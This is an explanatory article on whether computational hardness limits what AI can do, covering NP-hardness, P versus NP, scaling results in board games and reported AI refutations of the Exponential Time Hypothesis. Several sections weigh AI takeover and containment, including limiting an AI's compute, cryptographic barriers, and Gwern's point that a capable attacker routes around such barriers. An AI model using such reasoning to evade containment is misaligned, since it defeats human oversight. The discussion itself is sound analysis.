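# Do Computational Complexity Limits Bound What AI Can Solve in Practice?

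## What a hardness result says and what it leaves out

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Many useful tasks, such as scheduling, route planning and checking logical constraints, are NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every input. Some people infer that artificial intelligence must stay weak at such tasks, while others infer from AI's successes that the theory has no practical bearing. The question is how far the mathematics supports either inference.

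### Problems, instances and running time

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with infinitely many possible inputs, and an instance is one concrete input. The usual examples are the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and the travelling salesman problem. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to its variables makes a logical formula true. Instances arise when someone checks whether the requirements for a conference timetable or a circuit board are consistent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the input to the travelling salesman problem is a list of cities, the distances between them and a budget. The problem is to decide whether a round trip can visit every city exactly once and stay within the budget. It dates from the 19th century, and variants of it now arise in microchip manufacturing and X-ray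 crystallography, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*.

Both are yes-or-no questions, while a haulage firm wants the tour itself, preferably the shortest. But as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explains in his survey *P ?= NP* (2017), a fast method for answering the yes-or-no questions would also give a fast method for finding the solutions. A program can find the shortest tour's length by repeatedly checking whether a tour exists within some limit, halving the range of possible lengths each time. It can find a satisfying assignment by checking whether the formula is still satisfiable with the first variable set to true, setting that variable to false if not, and then moving on to the next.

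Theorists measure an algorithm's running time by counting its basic steps as a function of n, the size of the instance, such as the number of variables or cities. Instances of the same size can require vastly different numbers of steps, so the standard measure, worst-case time, uses the instance that requires the most. Theorists then look at how worst-case time grows as n increases, ignoring constant factors. A running time f(n) is O(g(n)) if some constant c exists such that f(n) is below c × g(n) for all sufficiently large n. Polynomial growth means a bound of the form n^k for some fixed k, such as n^3, which increases eightfold when n doubles. Exponential growth means something like 2^n, which doubles each time n increases by one.

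Complexity theory uses polynomial time as the border of "fast" for two technical reasons. If one polynomial-time procedure calls another, the combination still runs in polynomial time, and the border does not move when the type of computer changes. For example, a Turing machine, the simple one-tape device behind the formal definitions, can simulate a computer that jumps directly to any memory cell, using at most roughly the cube of the original number of steps.

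### A small formula worked by hand

In 3-SAT, the best-known version of satisfiability, the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Here is a formula with three variables and five clauses:

1. x or y or z
2. x or y or not z
3. x or not y or z
4. x or not y or not z
5. not x or y or not z

Suppose someone proposes x true, y false, z false. Clauses 1 to 4 hold because each contains x, and clause 5 holds because it contains "not z". The check takes at most fifteen look-ups, three per clause. Without a proposal, the obvious method is to go through the eight possible assignments in order:

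| x | y | z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | breaks clause 1 |
| false | false | true | breaks clause 2 |
| false | true | false | breaks clause 3 |
| false | true | true | breaks clause 4 |
| true | false | false | satisfies all five |

The search succeeds at the fifth attempt. If we add the clauses "not x or y or z", "not x or not y or z" and "not x or not y or not z", each of the eight assignments violates at least one clause. Exhaustive search then has to reject all eight before it can report that no solution exists, and no single assignment can serve as evidence for that answer.

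Each further variable doubles the number of assignments. Twenty variables give 2^20, or about a million cases, which a computer testing a billion per second finishes in a millisecond. Fifty variables give 2^50, or about 10^15 cases, which take thirteen days. A hundred variables give 2^100, or about 10^30 cases, which take about 40 trillion years. Checking a proposed answer is still fast with a hundred variables, because only about 1.3 million different three-variable clauses exist and even the longest such formula takes fewer than four million look-ups.

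Exhaustive search is rarely the best method, though. In the formula above, the first four clauses together rule out every case in which x is false, and anyone who notices this can skip half the table. Researchers have found similar shortcuts for many problems. In 1962 the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to solve the travelling salesman problem in about n^2 × 2^n steps, whereas trying every ordering of the cities takes n! (the product of all whole numbers up to n). For 20 cities, that is roughly 420 million steps instead of 2.4 × 10^18 orderings. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) lists packing, colouring and subset-sum among the problems for which researchers have undermined the old belief that nothing beats brute force. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*, means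 that the number of steps for 3-SAT need not even grow at a fully exponential rate.

### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems* (2018) gives two typical examples, deciding whether a number is prime and finding the shortest path between two points (strictly, the yes-or-no version of that problem). NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For SAT the evidence is a satisfying assignment, and for the travelling salesman problem it is a tour within the budget. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the everyday example of Sudoku, which is painstaking to solve but quick to check.

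NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", and it includes every problem in P, since a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and it was still open in early December 2026. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates it with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can easily check a proposed list of 300 names by looking at all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group in the network that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

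A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same yes-or-no answer, so any fast method for B also solves A. For example, the Hamilton cycle problem is to decide whether a traveller can make a round trip through every town on a map exactly once, using only the roads that join some pairs of towns. This becomes a travelling salesman instance if the distance between two towns is 1 when a road joins them and 2 otherwise, and the budget is the number of towns. A tour meets that budget exactly when every leg follows a road.

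A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. In the travelling salesman problem, deciding whether any tour fits within a given budget is NP-complete. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, but it is not a yes-or-no question, and a tour alone does not show that it is the shortest.

Stephen Cook in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently, proved that satisfiability is NP-complete by showing that every problem in NP reduces to it. Each problem in NP has a procedure for checking evidence, and that procedure can be built as a circuit of logic gates. The proof gives each gate a variable and adds clauses that force the variable to match the gate's output. For example, an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes "a or not c", "b or not c" and "not a or not b or c". One more clause requires the circuit's final output to be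 "accept". The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when some piece of evidence would pass the check. In 1972 Richard Karp used further reductions to show that the travelling salesman problem and many other familiar problems are NP-complete too, and tens of thousands are now known.

Looking back on that research in *P Versus NP*, Karp writes that most of the combinatorial problems people meet in their work are NP-complete and therefore "in all likelihood, hard to solve". The inference from "NP-complete" to "hard to solve" matters for AI, and its strength depends on what "solve" means.

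### What an NP-hardness theorem claims

Aaronson's survey reduces P ≠ NP to a single statement about 3-SAT. For every algorithm and every polynomial p, some instance exists on which the algorithm either gives a wrong answer or takes more than p(n) steps, where n is the instance's length. To prove a problem NP-hard is to prove that, if P ≠ NP, the same holds for that problem. The wording is exact, and four features of it bear on AI:

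- It concerns all instances. An algorithm meets the standard only if it is right and fast on every input, and the theorem guarantees only that some inputs defeat it. There must be infinitely many of these, because a programmer could patch a finite number with a table of stored answers, but they may still be rare.
- It concerns exact answers. A program that sometimes errs, gives up or returns a slightly longer tour has already failed the standard, however useful it may be.
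- It concerns sizes that grow without limit. No benchmark with a largest instance can confirm or contradict it.
- It yields a lower bound on running time only if P ≠ NP. The reduction is a proved fact, but the slowness it is supposed to imply remains a conjecture.

The last condition is easy to forget, because most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Proving it means ruling out every possible algorithm, including those that do not resemble a search. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow describes a deliberately absurd method for the friends problem. It represents the network as a table of numbers, computes certain characteristic values of that table, and answers "yes" if two values in prime-numbered positions differ by more than a set amount. The method does not work, but a proof has to rule it out along with infinitely many others. A 2025 journal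 article claimed that SAT requires essentially exhaustive search. In *Comment on "SAT requires exhaustive search"* (2026), Allender and Williams replied that the argument falls far short of a proof because it rests on an unwarranted assumption about all SAT algorithms.

### What lies outside the theorem

The definitions ignore constant factors and the size of the exponent. An algorithm that takes 2^1000 × n steps counts as fast even though no computer could finish it. One that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as slow, even though the formula gives only two steps for a million variables. Aaronson replies that such cases would be a strong objection if they were common, but that most of the problems in P that computer scientists care about have algorithms whose time grows as n, n^2 or n^3. This pattern in the problems people have studied so far makes polynomial time a good rule of thumb, but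 no theorem supports the rule.

The theory also assigns difficulty only to infinite families of instances, not to a single instance or a fixed size. Fortnow's article describes how the mathematician Bill Cook and colleagues found the shortest walking tour of 49,687 British pubs, about 64,000 kilometres long, and proved that no shorter one exists. The number of possible tours has more than 211,000 digits. This does not conflict with NP-hardness, which does not imply that any particular map is difficult.

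An NP-hardness proof also doesn't show which instances people will meet. Small changes in form can matter a great deal. For example, satisfiability is NP-hard with three literals per clause, but with two it can be solved in linear time. Instances from a given factory or airline may or may not have some comparable regularity. A problem that is NP-hard to solve exactly may also be easy to approximate. Choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them is NP-hard, but a simple, fast algorithm always finds a set at most twice the minimum size. For some other problems, even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

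The hardness is real despite these gaps. Jeremy Kun, a programmer and author, has argued against both exaggerating and dismissing it. In 2017 he wrote that NP-hardness models only the worst case. In Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023), he answered people who thought that SAT and the travelling salesman problem were "basically solved". At Google he had tried to fit data-centre planning into one large optimisation model, but quickly reached the limit of what the world's best solvers could handle in about twelve hours. He and his colleagues had to split the problem into parts and give up the guarantee of a best overall plan. Cryptography is a more systematic example of practical hardness, since its designers set out to produce instances that nobody can solve.

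### People, machines and two readings of P versus NP

If P ≠ NP, the limit applies to all classical digital computation, whatever the hardware, and Aaronson considers it plausible that it applies to human brains as well. The formal result is about Turing machines, so extending it to brains assumes that a Turing machine could simulate a brain with at most a polynomial slowdown. Using NP-hardness to show that people can do what AI cannot would require evidence that people quickly solve every instance of some NP-hard problem, and human dispatchers and timetable planners show no sign of doing so. They use heuristics, methods that often work well but carry no useful guarantee. A machine with better heuristics can outperform people even though the same limit applies to it.

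The theorem also covers only tasks whose results a program can check quickly. It doesn't cover composing a great symphony, because no one has a formal test of whether a symphony is great.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a blog post of 3 December 2026, Fortnow distinguishes the informal question of whether people can solve these problems efficiently from the formal question of whether P equals NP. He writes that the two are the same in spirit but could have different answers. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone ever to use, or P could differ from NP while SAT solvers and neural networks still "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

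A polynomial-time algorithm for NP problems could realistically be too slow to use. Levin described a procedure that runs all possible programs in rotation, a few steps at a time, tests their outputs, and stops when one passes. If P = NP, this procedure already finds a solution in polynomial time whenever one exists. But the right program may be astronomically far down the list, and Aaronson notes that the resulting overhead would cancel any practical benefit. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha similarly told Basu and Sabin that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

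The possibility that P ≠ NP and good solvers still exist is closer to present experience, and it is the one that matters for AI. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out a method that is fast and exact on every instance of an NP-hard problem. Existing solvers would work as well as they do now, and how often a given system encounters an instance it cannot handle would remain an open question.

### Limits that do not depend on P ≠ NP

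Some lower bounds don't depend on unproved assumptions. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can always solve more problems when given sufficiently more time, a result known as the time hierarchy theorem. It follows that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm. Undecidability is a stronger barrier, because no algorithm can solve an undecidable problem in every case, however long it runs. One such problem is determining whether any given program will eventually stop. SAT and the travelling salesman problem, by contrast, are decidable, because exhaustive search always finishes.

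Even an unconditional bound may have little bearing on a particular task, as chess shows. Perfect play on an n × n board, with no limit on the number of moves, provably takes exponential time. But the ordinary board has a fixed 64 squares, and winning a game does not require perfect play. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone, and Fortnow writes that the line of programs it belongs to easily beats any human player.

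## How growing cost limits what more computing power buys

A highly intelligent machine needs as much computation as a simple one to solve an NP-hard problem if both run the same algorithm. Several writers have inferred from this that even very capable AI would have only a modest advantage over people. The mathematics behind this inference is sound, but the inference also depends on assumptions about which tasks matter and how much a small advantage is worth.

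### The argument and its premises

An early version of this argument appeared in August 2005 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Phil Goetz proposed that the computation needed for reasoning grows exponentially with the number of things an agent reasons about. He concluded that people could keep an AI from outthinking them by giving it a tenth to a hundredth of a human's computing power. In a reply, *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), Mikko Särelä (2005) agreed that complexity theory matters here, because many interesting problems are NP-hard, but added that limiting an AI's computing power would achieve little if those problems had good approximation algorithms.

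Keith Adams gives a more confident version of this argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). Adams, who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", whereas "hardness" has an exact meaning that covers every possible solver. In Adams's view, hard problems occur often enough in ordinary settings to limit a superintelligent machine just as they limit people. Adams also says engineers could deliberately build barriers out of such problems, as cryptographers do, because the intractability results hold however smart the machine is.

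The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes two more holders of the view. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, so people who work at that boundary "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now. The writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to AI systems that design their successors. Gwern then fills in the steps that such arguments leave out:

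1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to difficult complexity classes.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

These premises would imply that no single AI has large long-term consequences. If many small effects also stay small in total, then all AIs together would have no large long-term consequences either. Gwern agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects the premises themselves. Premises 2 and 3, which are about size, do hold for any exact method whose cost grows exponentially. The other three are true of some tasks and false of others, so they are too weak to support a general conclusion about AI.

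### What a larger budget buys

Suppose an agent can run C basic steps. If solving an instance of size n takes a^n steps, the largest instance it can solve has size log C / log a. If solving it takes n^k steps instead, the largest size is C^(1/k). Multiplying C by a factor F therefore adds a fixed amount, log F / log a, to the largest size in the exponential case and multiplies it by F^(1/k) in the polynomial case.

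The table compares a budget of 10^15 steps, or about twelve days on a computer doing a billion steps per second, with a budget a thousand times larger.

| Cost of an instance of size n | Largest n with 10^15 steps | Largest n with 10^18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| n! (trying every order of n cities) | 17 | 19 |
| n^2 × 2^n (Bellman's method for the same problem) | 39 | 48 |
| 2^n (trying every assignment of n variables) | about 50 | about 60 |
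| 1.307^n | about 129 | about 155 |
| n^3 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

A thousandfold increase in computing power lets exhaustive search handle ten more variables in the same time. An algorithm whose running time grows as 1.307^n, roughly the best proven rate for 3-SAT before 2026, can handle 26 more. If running time grows as n^3, the same increase multiplies the solvable problem size by ten. The gains of ten and 26 variables don't depend on how much computing power the agent already has, so going from a million machines to a billion adds as many variables as going from one to a thousand.

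A better algorithm can raise the limit far more than extra computing power. At 10^15 steps, lowering the base from 2 to 1.307 raises the limit from about 50 variables to about 129. Exhaustive search would need 2^129 steps to handle 129 variables, roughly 7 × 10^23 times the original budget. The lower base also makes later hardware more useful, since each doubling of the budget adds 2.6 variables instead of one. For the travelling salesman problem, Bellman's method raises the limit from 17 cities to 39 on the same hardware. Trying every order of 39 cities would take about 2 × 10^31 times as many steps.

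This arithmetic weakens one of Gwern's replies. Gwern points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors, and that optimised code and specialised chips can make the same algorithm run orders of magnitude faster, enough to handle inputs two or ten times as large. That is correct for sorting and other tasks whose running time is a low-degree polynomial. But a thousandfold speed-up has the same effect as a thousand times more computing power, so when running time grows as 2^n, it adds only ten variables. Going from 50 variables to 100 would take a speed-up of about 10^15. The same limit applies to Gwern's further point that a capable agent can acquire more machines.

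The premise that a better agent can solve only slightly larger problems therefore holds for an agent that is merely faster or richer, but it can fail for one that finds new algorithms. Any rival who learns of a new algorithm also benefits. P ≠ NP would not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows at a lower exponential rate, or even slower than exponentially. The formulas above describe a particular algorithm, and only a proved lower bound can show that the problem itself requires such growth.

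### Which tasks have this cost

Gwern objects to the first premise mainly because hardness proofs concern exact answers to the worst instances of a very general problem, while an agent rarely needs exactness, worst-case guarantees and generality all at once. Practical instances often have structure that solvers can exploit, and a nearly optimal answer is often good enough. Even in sorting, a general method can be slower than a specialized one. Any method that works only by comparing pairs of items needs on the order of n log n steps to sort n items, but a program that knows the items are whole numbers within a limited range can count how often each occurs and finish in time proportional to n.

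An agent can also change the task. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at navigating, but its owner can remove most of the difficulty by painting white lines or putting barcodes on the floor. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Some useful tasks have no human competitor. Gwern's example is PlaNet, a neural network that estimates where a photograph was taken. The value of such a system depends little on how many steps the worst instance needs.

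Aaronson agrees that good heuristics and special structure sometimes make hard problems manageable, but warns against generalising from this. He thinks practical experience is biased because people do not attempt searches they know to be hopeless. His examples include searching for a ten-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time, and searching by brute force for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis up to a billion lines long. Both are NP search problems that would be worth considering if P equalled NP and the algorithm were practical.

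Gwern's account of the documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggests a limit to Adams's plan to contain AI with cryptographic methods. The US National Security Agency obtained protected data without any breakthrough in the underlying mathematics. It intercepted computers in the post, tapped private cables, stole keys and planted weaknesses in software. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of a problem such as factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. A barrier based on a hard problem stops an attacker who has to solve it, but an intelligent attacker would look for a way around it.

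### Perfect play and winning play

Board games allow a cleaner test, because for some of them the hardness requires no unproved assumption. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to an n × n board, is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and by the time hierarchy theorem none of them has a polynomial-time algorithm. (Gwern places Go in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is a weaker claim than Robson's.)

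Programs nevertheless beat every human at chess and Go on the standard boards. Gwern calls this awkward for Myhrvold, who named the two games as AI's most impressive successes in the same passage where he predicted lasting work for people on computationally hard problems.

To win, a program only needs to make fewer or smaller mistakes than its opponent, and human players have considerable room for improvement. According to figures Gwern collected, even top grandmasters, except at their very best, usually match the top move of the chess engine Rybka no more than 55% of the time, and professional Go players lose about 1.2% of their chance of winning with each move. A program can therefore play far better than people long before the computing power needed for perfect play becomes an obstacle.

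The usual measure of chess strength is the Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives the highest human rating as 2882, reached by Magnus Carlsen, and puts the best engines above 3600. People and engines earn their ratings in largely separate pools of games, so the difference is approximate. A 700-point gap would give the engine an expected score of about 98%.

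Hex shows how playing strength depends on both computing power and problem size. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same for any board size. The first player always has a winning strategy, but *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) reports that one is known only for boards up to 10 × 10. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) estimates that even a 7 × 7 board has about 10^22 positions.

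Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks with the AlphaZero method, in which a network improves by playing against itself with the help of a search. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training, had them play each other, and compared the strongest with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at these sizes. Four results bear on the argument:

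- Each step up in board size, such as from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8, multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven.
- The compute needed to do any better than random play grew fourfold per step.
- On a board of a given size, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, until play became perfect.
- Within that range, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

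The sevenfold growth agrees with the premise about size, since a thousandfold increase in compute would extend perfect play by only three or four board sizes. Even so, training took much less compute than a count of possibilities would suggest. From the smallest board to the largest, the number of ways to leave each cell empty or fill it with either colour grows by a factor of about 10^34, while the compute for perfect play, growing sevenfold with each size, increases by a factor of about 118,000. The networks matched MoHex in play, but this does not prove that they would choose correctly in every position.

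On a fixed board, by contrast, extra compute gives a large advantage. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 500 points, a player with ten times the compute would win about 95% of games. Jones compares the result for doubled compute with a toy contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times in three. In such a contest, a player with a modest advantage in resources wins a large share of games, even if neither player is close to perfect.

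Later work finds similar curves in other games, with some exceptions. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, describe playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago as a power of both training compute and network size. In checkers and Oware, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The larger networks became better at late positions, which recur unusually often in these two games, and worse at the early positions that matter more. Oware networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the decline did not mean that the networks had reached perfect play. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the approach to tasks without an opponent by comparing agents' results as if they had played each other. It again fits a rating that rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

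Searching longer during a game brings less regular returns. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors and measured it against limited versions of the engine Stockfish 13. It reached 1,658 Elo without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The last three tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 points. The final increase added about as much as doubling training compute did in Jones's Hex experiments. Some of the slowdown may come from running up to 16 searches in parallel at the larger budgets, since each then starts without the results of the others.

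More search also cannot make up for poor evaluation of positions, at least with moderate computing power. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose players against KataHex, a specialised neural network program, on a 13 × 13 Hex board. The general-purpose players scored 0% at every search limit from 100 to 1,600 simulated games per move. More search did help one of them against a weak opponent. In one run, a player that combined search with a hand-written style of evaluation played against the same evaluation without search, and its score rose from 11.5% with 100 simulations to 100% with 1,600.

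This evidence fits Aaronson's argument that hardness need not protect people from machines. To defeat humanity, he writes, robots would need only imperfect heuristics that are better than the imperfect ones people have inherited from a billion years of evolution, not a way to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. He is saying that P ≠ NP does not rule out such machines, and he does not estimate how likely they are. Machines already have better heuristics than people in chess, Go and Hex, but these games have fixed rules and a clear winner.

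### What a small lead is worth

The fourth premise, that slightly larger solutions bring slightly larger rewards, has no basis in complexity theory, which does not measure how much a solution is worth. Gwern gives counterexamples from competition. A horse that finishes a fraction of a second ahead wins the prize. A shipping company whose profit margin is only a few per cent of revenue gains a major advantage by removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes.

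Other rewards do level off. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) analyse when a lead in computing power keeps its value. They imagine two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, both developers approach that limit and the performance gap between them eventually vanishes. If the measure has no upper limit, then under mild conditions the gap vanishes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

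The double logarithm comes from the budgets' exponential growth. If one budget grows as a^t and the other as b^t, their logarithms are t × log a and t × log b. The ratio of these logarithms is constant, so taking the logarithm again leaves a constant difference.

Applied to the budget formula, the result counts against the premise that the best agent stays only slightly ahead. At a cost of 2^n, the largest solvable size grows as log C, which is faster than log log C. Suppose two agents both start at 50 variables, and one doubles its budget every year while the other doubles its budget every two years. After 20 years they can handle 70 and 60 variables, and the gap keeps growing by one variable every two years. So although a single budget increase helps little under exponential cost, an agent whose budget always grows faster keeps extending its lead.

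How much that lead matters depends on the task. Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap smartphone can already beat a world chess champion, so a stronger engine would gain almost nothing against human opponents. They contrast this with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, a goal with a ceiling of 100%. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task without help.

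For the second engineer, small improvements in reliability per step can make much longer tasks feasible. If a task consists of n steps and each fails independently with probability ε, the longest task with an even chance of success has about 0.69/ε steps. Reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles that length from about 69 steps to about 138, although the success rate per step rises only from 99% to 99.5%. Under one standard scaling law for language models, halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so the compute required can rise steeply even when the benefit is large.

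Gwern finds a similar pattern in animals. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a house mouse, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern doubts that behaviour improves in proportion, yet humans came to control most of the planet. The comparison is suggestive at best, since other things changed besides the number of neurons. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in an essay on long-term planning by AI that language, printing and the accumulation of knowledge matter more than the intelligence of individuals. They say Newton had an advantage over Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on, not because he was smarter.

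### Planning in an unpredictable world

That essay, Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, makes a stronger case for diminishing returns than the argument from NP-hardness does. They expect AI to surpass people in engineering, hacking and parts of science. They doubt that it will have a comparable advantage in long-term strategy, because events involving large numbers of people become unpredictable beyond some horizon, after which a sophisticated planner does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They compare this to weather forecasting, where complex simulations are far superior over a few days but their advantage shrinks over longer periods.

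The limit here is missing information, and it would remain even if P equalled NP. In a textbook chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. The forecast's length grows with the logarithm of the measurements' precision, much as the budget formula depends on the logarithm of the number of computing steps. Barak and Edelman do not claim that companies and countries are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense, so the rate at which real plans lose their value is uncertain.

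For evidence about people, they cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it, although the executives earned three times as much. The authors argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, executives would come from the top 0.1%. But the data cover only differences between people, so they cannot show how a much larger difference would affect strategy.

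They also argue that if each action in training has some chance of leading to a dead end, the probability of reaching a distant reward falls exponentially with the number of actions. If that chance is 5%, an agent gets through ten actions about 60% of the time but a hundred only 0.6% of the time, so it has little to learn from. Developers have still made progress. Fogelson and colleagues describe the length of task that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long people take, as growing exponentially. These tasks are still far shorter than the multi-year plans Barak and Edelman have in mind.

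Gwern's objection to the fifth premise, about long-term consequences, suggests that an agent can get around the forecasting horizon by compounding small advantages. An investor who earns one percentage point more than the market every year ends up with about twice as much after 70 years, without ever having to predict anything that far ahead. Similarly, an agent that makes slightly better decisions each week, and revises its plans as events unfold, could build a large lead with forecasts that reach only a few weeks. Software can also be copied. Training a world-class Go player takes more than 15 years, but a second copy of AlphaZero requires only another computer, so the total effect of AI need not be small even if each system's advantage is.

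Barak and Edelman would answer that the relevant opponents are people equipped with short-term AI of their own. In their thought experiment, a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competes against a firm run entirely by AI. Both have the same quick and accurate tools, so the second firm can stand out only through its long-range strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect superior intelligence to matter least. A reader commenting on the essay objected that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that works, so they would have to show that none does. The disagreement depends on how far ahead it is useful to plan and whether people keep control of equally good tools, and no hardness theorem settles either question.

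## Which hardness assumptions AI has refuted or proved

P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems, so theorists need stronger assumptions to argue that such a problem takes 2^n steps, or even 2^(n/10). In October 2026, AI systems refuted several of the most widely used of these assumptions, so an older claim that some task "requires exponential time" may no longer have support.

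### How a conditional lower bound works

A conditional lower bound starts from an assumed minimum running time for one problem and uses a reduction to derive a minimum for another. For example, 3-colouring is the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(0.02n) steps on n variables, and that a fast reduction turns each formula into a network of 10n points. An algorithm that coloured N points in 2^(0.001N) steps would then solve 3-SAT in about 2^(0.01n) steps, contradicting the assumption. By the same reasoning, colouring N points must take about 2^(0.002N) steps or more.

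The bound gets weaker as the reduction's output gets larger. For many problems on planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links, the usual reduction produces a network about the square of the formula's size. A network of N points therefore encodes only about √N variables, and the bound drops to 2^(c√N).

The output also tends to grow with the number of clauses, which can far exceed the number of variables. Theorists handle this with the sparsification lemma, which replaces a formula on n variables with at most 2^(ηn) formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of these formulas is. Since η can be any positive constant, however small, the extra computation does not invalidate the argument.

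If the assumption turns out to be false, the reduction is still correct but no longer supports the lower bound. The bound may still be true. Disproving it would require a faster algorithm for the second problem, which a reduction from 3-SAT does not provide.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables. ETH implies that better algorithms can't bring the base of the exponential, which stood at about 1.307, arbitrarily close to 1. ETH is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, because a 3-SAT algorithm taking 2^(√n) steps would refute ETH but leave P versus NP open.

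The strong version, SETH, implies ETH and concerns k-SAT, where clauses have up to k literals. It states that for every ε above 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Under SETH, the best possible running time approaches that of exhaustive search as k grows.

Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists some of the results theorists had derived from the two hypotheses. Under ETH, no algorithm can find k mutually linked points among n in time f(k) × n^(o(k)), whatever the function f, where o(k) is any quantity that eventually becomes smaller than every fixed fraction of k. Trying every group of k is therefore essentially optimal. SETH gave bounds even for problems in P, such as the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether two of n given bit strings have no 1 in the same position. Under SETH, no method is much faster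 than comparing all pairs once the strings are long enough.

### Two refutations in one week

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared a day later with an independent refutation. According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

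Both algorithms solve a harder problem than ETH requires, since they count the satisfying assignments instead of only detecting one. For every fixed clause length k they run in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and clauses. If the formula has at most a fixed number of clauses per variable, the log log n factor disappears.

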